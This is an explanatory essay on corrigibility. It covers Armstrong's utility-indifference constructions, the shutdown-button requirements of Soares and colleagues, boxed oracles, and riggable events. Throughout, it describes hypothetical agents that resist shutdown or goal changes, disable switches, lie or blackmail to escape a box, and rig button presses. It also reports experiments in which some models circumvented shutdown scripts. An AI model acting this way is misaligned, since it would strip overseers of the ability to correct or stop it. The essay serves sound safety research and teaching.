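# Corrigibility by substituting a modified utility function, compared with honest-report designs for boxed agents

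## Why agents resist correction, and why a boxed agent's answers are also actions

An artificial agent is corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction by its operators, including being switched off or having its goal changed. It tries neither to prevent such correction nor to provoke it. Designers want corrigibility because they are unlikely to specify a complicated goal correctly at the first attempt and will need to fix it. Unlike an ordinary program, an agent that can foresee an edit and work out what it would do to its goal may well try to stop its operators from making the edit.

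Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, is the main source of one family of proposals for dealing with this, which replace the agent's goal with a modified one so that the agent loses nothing if it is shut down or its goal is changed. He also worked on a related method for agents that only answer questions. It rewards the agent only in cases where nobody reads the answer, so the agent has no reason to report anything but its true estimate. Both ideas are based on the same theory of how an agent chooses.

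### Expected utility and the off switch

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers, each weighted by the outcome's probability given that action. An expected utility maximiser takes the action with the highest expected utility. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, gives the economists' reason for expecting capable agents to work this way: an agent that doesn't can lose resources without getting anything it values in return.

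Omohundro's example is a robot that plays chess. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its utility is the number of games it wins this month, and that there is a 50% chance someone will switch it off before it starts. If it leaves the switch alone, it wins either 100 games or none, so its expected utility is 50. If it first disables the switch, it loses time worth 10 games but cuts the chance of a shutdown to 10%, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 90 = 81. The robot therefore disables the switch. It does this even without a wish to survive, because its utility depends only on winning games and it can't win any while switched off.

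The same reasoning applies beyond robots, as *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* shows with casino bets. A gambler with an even chance of winning 100 dollars or 10 dollars expects 55. If the casino offers to cut the top prize to 90 dollars and raise the chance of winning it to three in four, the gambler expects 70 and should accept. Giving up some of a prize to make it more likely is often a good trade, and the robot's 10 lost games are such a trade.

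The same problem arises if the programmers leave the power on but plan to rewrite the robot's function so that it counts games of checkers instead of chess. The rewritten robot would win many games of checkers and none of chess. But the robot decides whether to allow the rewrite using its old function, which values a month of checkers at zero, the same as a month without power. It therefore protects its function as it protected its switch. Telling it that chess was a mistake does not help. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which set out the problem in its usual form, points out that an agent may fully understand that its programmers meant to give it a different goal. The change still rates poorly under its current goal, so the agent has reason to prevent it, and perhaps to deceive the people who would make it.

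Omohundro allows three exceptions. A utility function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the time during which the stored function has the value zero. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its function that it never expects to use. An agent in a conflict might add a preference for retaliation and show it to its opponent as a deterrent. He regards the first two as unlikely in practice, and none of the three gives an agent a reason to let its programmers correct it.

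*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned the argument into theorems. The paper models an agent that can rewrite itself at any step, and concludes that this ability is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of a rewrite and judges the future by its current utility function. It illustrates the danger with another chess player, which finds a bug in its text interface that lets a certain command set its utility to 1, whatever happens on the board. An agent that scores the future by whatever function it will hold at the time sends the command, and then only has to stop anyone from undoing it. Judging the future by the current function keeps an agent from corrupting its own goal, but also makes it count every correction from outside as a loss.

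How well this describes real systems is disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that an agent will try to stay on just because doing so helps with one of its goals. An agent may have many goals, and these may include respecting what people want. He also argues that an agent should treat a shutdown request as evidence that carrying on would lead to disaster, and may then prefer to stop. He compares this to his dog, which would rather eat what it finds in the street but drops it when told to.

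Soares and colleagues had already considered agents that are unsure of their own utility function and learn it from people, and they were not reassured. Programmers might tell such an agent to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, expecting to be able to voice their dissatisfaction if something goes wrong. The agent would study whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and would resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop the drugging. The agent will heed a request to stop only if its rule for learning what people want gives the request the right weight, and that rule may be what needs correcting. Thorstad would reply that it is a strong assumption that an agent would be this indifferent to an emphatic warning, and that the assumption needs defending. That seems fair as a point about how likely the problem is.

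Experiments give mixed evidence on whether AI models resist shutdown. In the study that Thorstad examines most closely, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the models were instructed to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that telling three leading models how to shut themselves down eliminated the resistance, which suggests that unclear instructions explain a good part of it. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a paper on how to test models with mid-task shutdown requests, still cites evidence that some models tamper with a shutdown mechanism to finish their work. However, nobody built these models to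 maximise an explicit utility function, so their behaviour is weak evidence either way about the agents Armstrong's constructions are meant for, which maximise a single function and can foresee the shutdown.

### Five requirements for a shutdown button

Soares and colleagues reduced the problem to a small model. The agent acts once, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers start with a base utility, u_N, which is their first and possibly flawed attempt to write down what they want, and a shutdown utility, u_S, which rewards shutting down safely. The task is to combine the two into a substituted utility, U, that meets five requirements:

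1. U gives the agent reason to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no reason to prevent the press.
3. U gives it no reason to press the button itself, or to bring the press about in some other way.
4. U gives it reason to build successor agents (subsystems, new agents, rewritten versions of itself) only if these obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises u_N.

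In 2015, the researchers knew of no utility function U that met all five conditions, and they did not expect anyone to fit shutdown buttons like these to real machines. Shutdown is the crudest form of correction, and they studied it because it is simple enough to specify formally.

The third requirement is needed because rewarding the agent for shutting down, one way to satisfy the second, can give it a reason to cause a press. If the chess robot gets 150 for shutting down after a press, and the chance of a press is one half, playing on is worth 125, the average of 150 and the 100 it gets if there is no press. Spending 10 games' worth of time misbehaving, which raises the chance of a press to nine in ten, is worth 144. A robot that cannot reach its own button would have to alarm its programmers into pressing it, and Soares and colleagues warn that it might deliberately do harm to achieve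 this.

Thorstad drops this requirement because he does not assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage a shutdown when its own actions would lead to catastrophe. In his version, the agent should shut down on request in the circumstances that matter, should not try to prevent the request, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. He has in mind an agent that foresees a disaster and raises the alarm, whereas Soares and colleagues were worried about one that creates a danger to collect the reward for being shut down. A requirement that ruled out only staged alarms would be better than either a full ban or none, but the difference between honest and staged alarms is hard to write into a utility function. Armstrong's approach keeps the ban, since an agent that is indifferent to whether the button is pressed gains nothing by causing the press.

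In 2016 Armstrong was using the word "corrigibility" for his particular method. His post *Double Corrigibility* describes corrigibility as an attempt to let an AI change its values safely, without the AI trying to cause or avoid the change, by adding terms that cancel whatever it expects to gain or lose. A commenter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where three of the four people who wrote *Corrigibility* worked, objected that this method was called "utility indifference" and was only one attempt at the broad, vague problem that "corrigibility" stood for. The commenter said that people still working towards probability theory might call their whole subject "managing uncertainty", and that it would be confusing to give that name to one of their early attempts. Armstrong accepted the point, and his replacement post, *Double indifference is better indifference*, calls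 utility indifference a technique for corrigibility.

According to the replacement post, the agent is indifferent only to the changes of utility that its designers have set it up to accept, and will still resist any other. Soares and colleagues ask much more of a corrigible agent. It should tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, not manipulate or deceive its programmers, repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it builds new systems. An agent could have perfect utility indifference about one button and still fail most of these requirements.

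### Why not simply forbid it?

Soares and colleagues reject the obvious remedy of keeping the agent's original utility function and subtracting penalties for deceiving the programmers, blocking the shutdown button, or building machines that have no button. An agent that knows its function is not the one its programmers intended still gains if they believe that all is well. Because the penalty for deception applies only to what its definition covers, the agent now has reason to search for some exotic way of shaping their beliefs that the definition misses.

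Soares and colleagues object to running code that searches for ways to harm its programmers, even if the search would find nothing. They think it is a mistake to run such code and rely on its failing. They compare the penalty to a refrigerating element installed in a toaster because the heating coil burns the bread. Omohundro similarly argues that a system with a built-in revulsion against changing its own code might build a proxy agent to run the changed computation, or add an interpreter on top of its code and change that. The force of the argument depends on how many workarounds a definition leaves open, and it is hard to imagine a definition of something as loose as deception that leaves none.

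### The agent in the box

One can also block an agent physically, by taking away its means of acting. A boxed agent can affect the world only through a restricted output channel, and researchers call one that only answers questions an oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, grant that the box is perfect and find that a problem remains, because people read the answers and act on them. (If they did not, there would be little point in building the thing.)

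An expected utility maximiser therefore treats an answer as one more action, and ranks possible answers by the consequences of giving them. Imagine that the chess robot is in a box where it can play its games but cannot reach its switch, and the operator asks whether it is working as intended. Suppose the truthful answer, "no", leaves the chance of a shutdown at one half, while a false "yes" lowers it to one in ten. The robot then expects 50 games if it tells the truth and 90 if it lies. Unlike disabling the switch, lying also takes no time away from chess.

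Armstrong and O'Rourke list other routes to escape: feigned benevolence, blackmail, bribery, or answers whose subtle effects on the world lead to the agent's release. Nobody knows how easy it would be to manipulate people in these ways, though in informal role-plays the person playing the oracle persuaded the supervisor to let it out surprisingly often. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one of its possible outputs would lead to its escape, and that escape brings it the highest possible reward. Under these assumptions, the oracle gives that output whatever the question. The assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, because a design that is safe against this oracle should be safe against weaker ones.

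An oracle with no interest in escape can mislead as well. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe companies whose investors and customers react to a published forecast. Each company's profit is 70% of what it would have been without the forecast, plus 60% of the forecast itself. Take a company that would have made 6. If the oracle forecasts 6, the company makes 7.8, so publishing the forecast makes it wrong. The only forecast that comes true is 10.5, so an oracle rewarded for accuracy would announce 10.5 and cause that profit. Worse, an oracle whose utility rose with the profit itself would announce a plainly false number. A forecast of 20, for example, would lead to a profit of 16.2, more than double the profit after a forecast of 6. A stronger box would not help, because the oracle affects profits through its answers, which the box has to let out.

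Penalties and boxes leave intact the agent's motive to interfere with its button or slant its answers, so designers must guess every way it might act on that motive. Could a change to the utility function remove the motive, so that the agent gains nothing from this behaviour and designers don't have to block it?

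## Replacing the utility function so that an event makes no difference

The simplest change gives the agent a fixed amount of utility for shutting down after its shutdown button is pressed and otherwise leaves the base utility u_N unchanged. The first two theorems of Soares and colleagues show why the amount is hard to set. The agent will use resources to prevent the press if the amount is too low, and to cause one if it is too high.

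Theorem 1 concerns an action that makes a press less likely but costs the agent something, such as deceiving the programmers. Let b be what the action is worth if nobody presses the button, c its cost compared with leaving the button alone, p the chance of no press if the agent leaves the button alone, and δ the amount by which the action raises that chance. The agent takes the action whenever the reward for shutting down is below

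b − pc/δ.

For the chess robot, which gives up 10 of its 100 games to cut the chance of a shutdown from 0.5 to 0.1, this comes to 90 − (0.5 × 10)/0.4 = 77.5. Theorem 2 covers the opposite case, in which the robot misbehaves to get its button pressed. With the earlier numbers, it will do so for any reward above 102.5.

Any reward between 77.5 and 102.5 makes both tricks unprofitable, so a rough guess is good enough when the robot has to give up this many games for each trick. If it gives up only one game per trick, the safe range shrinks to between 97.75 and 100.25. As that number approaches zero, the only safe reward is 100, exactly what the robot gets if nobody presses the button. In their simplest model, Soares and colleagues therefore set the reward equal to the most the agent can get from u_N without a press.

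When designers build an agent, they may not know how much utility it will expect from carrying on, and that amount can change widely once the agent is running. If the agent wins the lottery, it has more to lose from a shutdown, and so has a reason to prevent one. If it suffers a setback, the fixed reward for being shut down looks better than carrying on, and it has a reason to get its button pressed. The reward therefore has to change with the agent's own expectations.

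### Armstrong's construction

Armstrong had already worked out an adjustment of this kind in *Utility indifference* (2010). He imagines a guard ready to set off explosives and destroy an AI at the first sign that it is turning against people. A clever AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard before revolting. But if it rated being blown up as highly as succeeding, it would have no reason to do so. In his informal post *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, he gives an example in which a revolt that ignores the guard fails 1% of the time for reasons other than the explosives, while one that deals with the guard first fails 2% of the time because the plan is more complicated. The indifferent AI would choose the simpler plan, and the guard could blow it up.

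Designers can't simply write in the right value for an explosion, because they don't know what a successful revolt is worth to the AI. (If they did, they would set that value to zero and do without the explosives.) Armstrong's method instead takes the value from the AI's own utility function, u, however complicated it is. Let X be the event to which the agent should be indifferent, here the explosion. The construction has three steps:

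1. Take all the possible worlds in which X either happens or fails to happen at the appointed moment, and sort them into groups. Two worlds belong to the same group if they have the same history up to that moment.
2. For each group g, compute two expected utilities: E(u | g, X), the average over the worlds where X happens, and E(u | g, no X), the average over the worlds where it does not.
3. Leave the utility of every world without X unchanged. For every world w with X, subtract the first average and add the second:

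U(w) = u(w) − E(u | g, X) + E(u | g, no X).

The proof of indifference is short. Within a group, the average of U over the worlds with X is

E(u | g, X) − E(u | g, X) + E(u | g, no X) = E(u | g, no X),

which is also the average of U over the worlds without X. If q is the chance of X, the expected utility of the group is q × E(u | g, no X) + (1 − q) × E(u | g, no X) = E(u | g, no X). The q has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. Nothing the agent learns before X can upset the balance either. The worlds in a group are identical until then, so any piece of evidence rules out the whole group or none of it.

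Armstrong's first attempt did not group worlds by shared history. It compared the average value of all worlds with X to the average of all worlds without it, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found the flaw. For example, an agent might consider four equally likely worlds, two without X, worth 2 and 0, and two with X, both worth 0. The averages are 1 without X and 0 with it, so the correction adds 1 to each world with X to make them equal. If the agent then learns something that rules out the second world of each pair, the remaining worlds are worth 2 without X and 1 with it, which gives the agent a reason to prevent X. Grouping by shared history puts the first world of each pair in one group and the second in another. The corrected values are then 2 and 0 both with and without X, so the averages stay equal whatever the agent learns.

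Suppose an agent assigns utility 8 to survival and 0 to detonation, and the chance of detonation is 0.5. The agent can give up 1 unit of utility to cut that chance to 0.1. It makes this choice before any detonation, so the possible worlds fall into two groups according to what it chooses.

| | Does not pay | Pays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detonation | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Base utility if it survives | 8 | 7 |
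| Base utility if it is destroyed | 0 | −1 |
| **Expected base utility** | **4** | **6.2** |
| Substituted utility if it survives | 8 | 7 |
| Substituted utility if it is destroyed | 0 − 0 + 8 = 8 | −1 − (−1) + 7 = 7 |
| **Expected substituted utility** | **8** | **7** |

The agent pays to make the detonation less likely under the base utility but not under the substituted one, because the detonation then makes no difference to its utility. For the same reason, it would refuse to pay to make the detonation more likely.

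One reader of the informal post thought that this assumed the hard part was already solved. If designers know the utility function, they can check whether the AI prefers the outcomes they want, and if they don't know it, they have nothing to correct. Armstrong replied that being able to read a function is very different from working out whether it will lead to outcomes people like. That answers half of the objection, but the same reader also doubted that a real AI would keep its utility calculation in a separate piece of code, and without one designers would have nowhere to attach the correction.

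Someone also has to sort the worlds into groups. Armstrong thinks people are unlikely to manage this and that the AI would do it much better. But he considers it potentially dangerous to leave the job to the AI, especially if the AI is rewriting itself at the same time.

### Why the event should be random

Armstrong recommends that X be something like a quantum measurement, partly because its probability is constant. This lets the agent start with a rough sorting and refine it later, because if X is equally likely in every group, merged groups balance as well. It also lets people check the agent, since they can use even a crude version of its utility function to test whether the worlds with and without X come out equal on average.

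The other reason is that certainty about X leads to a division by zero. To compute E(u | g, no X), the agent adds up the utilities of the worlds without X, each multiplied by its probability, and divides by the total probability of those worlds. If it becomes certain beforehand that X will happen, both numbers are zero. This would happen to the agent in the worked example if it learned that the detonator could not fail, because it would have to average the value of surviving over worlds it knows to be impossible. Depending on how the designers wrote the program, dividing zero by zero may cause an error at a critical moment. A quantum measurement avoids this problem because its outcome stays uncertain until it happens, however much the agent knows. Armstrong's second choice is a coin toss in a chaotic environment.

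*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes how to build such an event into an off switch. The button sends a signal along a wire, and somewhere on the wire a random event either lets the signal through or blocks it. The designers need to define only this event for the agent, which is much easier than defining "somebody presses the button". They can make a blocked signal extremely rare, so that the button works in practice, but they should not make it impossible, because the agent's calculation uses the worlds where the signal is blocked.

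Because the design uses a random event, the agent rates a shutdown as highly as a world in which somebody pressed the button and the signal failed. Another reader of the informal post pointed out that this world may be much worse for the agent than one in which nobody pressed the button. The AI would still avoid alarming the guard, who might have other ways to stop it, such as telephoning the power plant. It would therefore seem cooperative until it was strong enough to survive everything except the explosives. Armstrong agreed that the explosives might make little difference in that case, though he hoped people would gain some time while the AI dealt with the other precautions. He also warns that an indifferent agent has no reason to look after the button, and might take it apart if it needs the materials.

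### The version for a shutdown button

Soares and colleagues adapted the construction to their model with two actions, one before the programmers decide whether to press the button (a1) and one after. Their substituted utility is

U = u_N if nobody presses the button,
U = u_S + f(a1) if somebody does,

where the correction is

f(a1) = E(u_N | no press, a1) − E(u_S | press, a1).

The first part of f is a bonus that makes up for what the agent would have achieved without a press, so the agent has no reason to prevent one. The second part is a penalty equal to what the agent expects to get from shutting down, so it has no reason to cause one. Suppose a safe shutdown is worth 20 to the chess robot under u_S. If the robot leaves its switch alone, f is 100 − 20 = 80, and it expects 100 whether or not there is a press. If it spends 10 games disabling the switch, f is 90 − 20 = 70, and it expects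 90 in both cases, so it leaves the switch alone.

To calculate f, one can first work out the agent's second action after a press from u_S alone. This avoids circularity, even though the second action depends on U and U contains f, because f depends only on the first action. By the time of the second action, f is a constant, and adding the same constant to every option does not change which option is best.

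Soares and colleagues prove three theorems about this agent:

- Theorem 3: once it observes a press, the agent chooses its second action exactly as a maximiser of u_S would. In other words, it shuts down.
- Theorem 4: of two first actions, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected u_N given that there is no press. It will not accept any loss of u_N, however small, just to change the probability of a press.
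- Theorem 5: the agent chooses its first action exactly as a maximiser of u_N would if it believed that nobody was going to press the button. If nobody does, it goes on maximising u_N.

The proof of Theorem 4 repeats Armstrong's cancellation. After a press, the expected utility is E(u_S | press, a1) + f(a1), which equals E(u_N | no press, a1). Without a press, it is also E(u_N | no press, a1). The overall expectation therefore has this value whatever the chance of a press.

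Theorem 3 satisfies the first of the five requirements for a shutdown button, and Theorem 5 satisfies the last, on one reading of "otherwise, the agent maximises u_N". Soares and colleagues show that Theorem 4 does not settle the second and third requirements, which forbid giving the agent any reason to prevent or cause a press, although it seems to. An agent that acts as if nobody will press the button can be led to make bad bets. Their model is also very small, and an agent that acts and observes many times needs a separate bonus and penalty for every partial history.

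### Changing the goal

Shutdown is a special case of changing an agent's goal, and *Motivated Value Selection* extends the method to the general case. Armstrong considers agents that learn their values from people while they work. Such an agent's existing values give it a reason to influence what it learns, for example by asking people who are likely to give the answer it prefers. He calls this motivated value selection.

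His example, borrowed from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard, is an agent that gives equal weight to two possible goals, baking cakes and killing people. It can bake one cake or kill three people, and it can first ask which goal is right. If it doesn't ask, it kills three people, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 under its current equal weighting. If it asks, it is equally likely to end up baking one cake, worth 0.5 under the same weighting, or killing three people, worth 1.5. The expected value of asking is therefore only 1, so the agent doesn't ask.

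One repair is to have the agent rate each outcome by the values it would hold in that outcome, but this does not always make it ask. When it can't predict the answer, asking is worth 2, the average of 1 and 3, and staying ignorant is worth 1.5, so it asks. If it can already guess that the answer will be "cake", asking is certain to lead to one cake, worth 1. Staying ignorant is still worth 1.5, so the agent again doesn't ask.

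Armstrong works out a condition that would rule out such evasions. Whatever the agent does, and given any fact, its expected future estimate of which goal is right must equal its present estimate. He doesn't know how to build an agent that meets this condition, and suspects the condition may be too strict to be useful. He therefore falls back on compensation, which he considers less elegant but more direct.

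Let u be the agent's present goal and v the new one. As with the off switch, the instruction to change goals passes through a random event that almost always lets it through and very rarely blocks it for good. When the goal changes, the agent's utility becomes

U = v + E(u | no change) − E(v | change).

The last two expectations make up the compensatory term. It adds what the agent would have expected to achieve under the old goal and subtracts what it expects to achieve under the new one. On average v and E(v | change) cancel, so the agent expects the same total as if it had kept its old goal.

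A commenter on the forum LessWrong recently illustrated the idea with two people walking around London. Bob is walking to Tower Bridge and will get £1 for every minute left until midnight when he arrives. Alice carries a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. Suppose she presses it at 11 p.m., when Bob is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 minutes from the cathedral. He was expecting £40 and would now get only £30, so the rules add £10 to his reward. If the cathedral were closer than the bridge, the rules would subtract the difference instead. Bob therefore has no reason to grab the button or to keep it from Alice.

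The sum has to reflect Bob's prospects when Alice presses the button, including the traffic at that moment. The rules can list in advance what Bob gets for every place and time, or whoever pays him can calculate it afterwards, so the button itself need not calculate anything. An artificial agent doesn't need money, since its designers can compensate it in utility, as the post *Proper value learning through indifference* suggests.

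Theorem 4.1 of *Motivated Value Selection* shows that, in general, the agent maximises u until the change and v afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. The expectations must be finite, so the utilities must be bounded, or the agent must at least be able to produce only a bounded amount of utility. If the goal changes several times, each change adds its own compensatory term, and the total the agent expects stays at its initial value.

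Part of the proof shows that the agent gains nothing by preparing for its new goal. Suppose the chess robot expects to win 100 games if it keeps playing chess and 300 if its programmers switch it to checkers. After the switch, its utility is the number of checkers wins, minus 300, plus 100. If it practises checkers beforehand and raises its expected wins to 400, the deduction rises to 400 too. Likewise, Bob won't spend even an extra minute to take a route that passes close to both the bridge and the cathedral.

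This lack of foresight can be useful. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a robot that hands out wristbands at the door of a concert hall to people who are old enough to drink, and later works at the bar. Half the visitors are old enough, and judging by looks is right two-thirds of the time. At the door, the robot loses a point for asking to see someone's ID. It also loses a point if a human check, which happens 1% of the time, shows that it made the wrong decision. At the bar, it gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without. If the robot maximises the sum of these rewards, it gives everyone a wristband, because this earns an average of 0.99 points per visitor, compared with about 0.50 for giving wristbands only to people who look old enough.

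Armstrong and O'Rourke then treat the two jobs as two successive goals and add a compensatory term when the robot switches between them. The credit for the old goal is the best result the robot could still achieve under it, so they need no random event that might block the change. The term cancels everything the robot expects to earn at the bar, so only the penalties count at the door. These average 1/200 of a point if the robot gives everyone a wristband and 1/300 if it goes by looks, so it goes by looks. It later serves drinks to whoever has a wristband.

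In other cases the same indifference is wasteful. Suppose the chess robot can win either 10 games today or 30 games in a tournament next week, and knows that its programmers will switch it to checkers tomorrow. It waits for the tournament, even though it will no longer be playing chess by then. It does this because its compensation depends on how many games it would have won if its goal had stayed the same, which is 30 if it waits and 10 if it doesn't. Armstrong proves that the agent behaves this way and considers the result important because it shows that the agent does not plan around the change. For the same reason, the agent will give up anything it is going to value after the change for a tiny gain toward its present goal. Armstrong accepts that this may be undesirable, but says that indifference requires it.

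## Acting as if the button will not be pressed

Theorem 5 implies that the indifferent agent compares its first actions using only the worlds where nobody presses its button, however likely a press is. This does harm mainly because the agent can influence which worlds those are. Soares and colleagues show that it can exclude unlucky outcomes from the comparison by causing its button to be pressed when they occur.

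### Managing the news

Their example is a coin toss. Under u_N, the agent gets 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can just watch, or it can first build a tiny arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. Nobody else will press the button. If the agent just watches, the button stays up however the coin lands, so the agent expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

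If the agent builds the arm, the button is not pressed only when the coin lands heads. The chance of heads given no press is therefore 1, so the agent computes 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10 and builds the arm.

The coin is still fair, so half the time it lands tails, the arm presses the button, and the agent shuts down. The agent has no reason to resist, because the correction f then gives it the 10 it expected from the worlds without a press.

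Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory for promoting "an irrational policy of managing the news". For an agent that has built the arm, an unpressed button is good news about the coin, although the arm has no effect on the coin.

The good outcome can be as unlikely as you like. Suppose the chess robot can stake its 100 games on a lottery ticket that has one chance in a million of winning it 1,000 games. The ticket is worth a thousandth of a game. But if the robot arranges for the button to be pressed whenever the ticket loses, it values the ticket at 1,000 games and buys it. A robot that can't reach its own button could commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it is unlucky, so that its programmers press the button.

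The agent can also have reason to prevent presses. If someone else has built an arm that presses the button on heads, the only worlds without a press are those with tails, which are worth 0. By removing the arm, the agent raises its expected utility back to 5. In a more worrying case, the programmers tend to shut the agent down when it receives what it regards as very good news. They might have excellent reasons, since u_N may be flawed, but the agent has reason to influence them until they stop doing this. It therefore has reasons both to cause presses and to prevent them, despite Theorem 4.

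### Intervening on the button

Soares and colleagues suggested that some form of counterfactual reasoning might cure this, and left the details for later. The usual tool is an intervention, written do(no press). To condition on "no press", the agent throws away every world where a press happens and looks at what remains. To intervene, it keeps all the worlds and sets the button to "unpressed" in each of them, whatever would otherwise have pressed it. This changes only the things that the button itself affects, and the coin isn't one of them. With the arm in place, the agent now computes

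E(u_N | do(no press), arm) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5,

the same as for watching. If the arm costs anything to build, the agent won't build it.

Designers must be careful where they apply the intervention. If they use it only to calculate the bonus in f, the agent gets a bonus of 5 instead of 10 after tails and a press. Heads still brings 10, so the arm is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, and the agent still builds it. The bonus must also account for what the agent has seen by then. After tails, the agent would have received 0 if the button had not been pressed, so the bonus should be 0, and the arm is worth 5 again.

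Readers of the 2015 paper worked out a repair of this kind in an online discussion. One of the paper's authors replied that MIRI had already found something similar but wasn't very confident in it, because it had taken them a while to notice the coin problem in the first version.

The discussion soon revealed that the intervention removes the agent's wishful thinking about the coin but not about the button. Suppose a press is certain and someone offers the agent a deal in which it gives up 1 unit of utility now and gets 2 back if there is no press. The agent is bound to lose 1, but it accepts because it evaluates the deal as if the button were unpressed, in which case it would gain 1. It might help to define a "press" as a signal inside the machine, separate from the human finger on the button. The agent would then refuse a deal that depended on the finger, because the intervention does not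 change what the finger does, but it would still accept one that depended on the signal.

### Betting on a blocked signal

Armstrong's own version of indifference avoids the coin trick in a different way. In his version, a random event very rarely blocks the shutdown signal. After a shutdown, the agent gets the credit it would have expected if the button had been pressed but the signal had been blocked. If the arm presses the button on tails, the agent compares tails with a shutdown to tails without one. Its credit is 0, and the arm is worth 5.

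Benja Fallenstein, who worked on the 2015 paper, accepted without proof that this version seems immune as long as the agent can't influence the random event. If the agent can influence it, the trick works again. The agent makes sure somebody presses the button, and arranges for the signal to fail only if its lottery ticket wins. It evaluates the ticket in the worlds where the signal fails, and the ticket has won in all of them.

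Fallenstein's main reply was that even a perfectly random event leaves the agent acting on false probabilities. The agent ignores the worlds where the signal gets through and transfers their probability to the worlds where it fails. Suppose the chance of a failure is 1 in 10^100. The agent could offer a businessperson a bet in which it has its own button pressed, hands over everything it owns if the signal gets through, and receives ten times as much if the signal fails. The businessperson should gladly accept, and the agent would almost certainly lose everything.

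Armstrong and O'Rourke treat the same effect as a tool, which they call effective disbelief. Let Z be an event that the agent can't influence, with probability q. Designers pay the agent a fixed amount c if Z happens and its normal reward R if it doesn't. Its expected reward is

q × c + (1 − q) × E(R | no Z).

Since the agent can't change q or c, all it can do is raise E(R | no Z). It would do the same if it believed Z was impossible, so it would bet against Z at any odds.

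In the concert-hall example, the designers reward the robot only when a human checks the visitor's ID. The human corrects any wrong wristband, so the robot can't sell more drinks by handing out extra wristbands, and it judges visitors by their looks to keep its penalties down. It acts as if a human checked every visitor, though a human checks only one in a hundred. This false belief is useful because nobody at the concert hall offers the robot bets on whether a human will check.

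### Events the agent cannot rig

The coin trick depends on the agent's ability to change the chance of a press. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event riggable if the agent can change its probability by its choice of policy (its rule for choosing actions given everything it has seen and done). An event is unriggable if, at every point, its probability is the same under all policies. They propose tying the agent's reward to an unriggable event that stands in for the riggable one.

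Their policy counterfactual replaces the event X with the event Y that X would have happened if the agent had followed some fixed default policy, π0, from the start. If h is the agent's history so far and s a possible starting state of the world, then

P(Y | h) = the sum over all s of P(s | h) × P(X | s, π0).

The first factor is the agent's estimate of the starting state, before it took any action. The second is the chance of X from that state under the default policy. Neither depends on the policy the agent follows from now on. The agent may learn more about the starting state by acting, but it can't change what that state was.

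For the concert robot, X is the event that a visitor has a wristband, and the default policy is to ask everyone for ID. Asking everyone would be inefficient, but the robot doesn't have to follow this policy. The policy is used only to define Y, the event that a visitor would have got a wristband if the robot had followed it. Y is true if and only if the visitor is old enough to drink. When the reward for serving drinks depends on Y, the robot gains nothing from giving out extra wristbands, so it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough.

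The same method deals with the coin. If the default is just to watch, nobody would have pressed the button, so a press by the arm makes no difference to the agent's goal, and the arm is worth 5. But a press by the programmers may make no difference either. If they press the button because the agent has started to do something alarming, they would not have pressed it under a default of sitting still, so the agent carries on. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that the method is no use if people are meant to control the agent in the actual world.

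They offer a different method for that purpose, which they call a causal counterfactual, although it doesn't use an intervention. The designers look for two unriggable events, one to represent X and one to represent its absence. Each event's probability must never exceed the lowest probability the agent could give to what that event represents, and the agent must never be able to rule out both events. Once X is certain whatever the agent does, only the reward for X counts, so people's actual choice decides what the agent pursues.

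At the concert hall, the two events are a human check that finds a valid ID and one that finds none. The robot gains a point for serving a drink in the first case, loses a point in the second, and gets nothing for serving anyone the human didn't check. The robot sees no sign of a check that confirms its decision, so it can't tell which visitors affect its score and has to treat them all as if they do.

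It is hard to see how this could work for a shutdown button when the agent is powerful. If the agent could force or prevent a press, the lowest probability it could give to a press, or to no press, would be zero. Both stand-in events would then have probability zero, which the definition forbids.

### Stratified indifference

Armstrong (2017), in *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, was dissatisfied with his random event for another reason. The event makes the AI indifferent between a successful change of its utility and a failed attempt, after which people might panic or try again. He wanted the AI to be indifferent between people choosing one utility, u, and people choosing another, v.

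His example shows a problem with the coin trick. People will later choose u or v with equal probability unless the AI interferes. The AI holds a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning. If the ticket wins, the AI can use the money to raise whichever utility people chose to 1. Otherwise u stays at 0 and v at 0.5. If the AI doesn't interfere, it expects 0.1 when people choose u and 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 when they choose v, an average of 0.325. But it could rig the choice so that people choose u if and only if the ticket wins.

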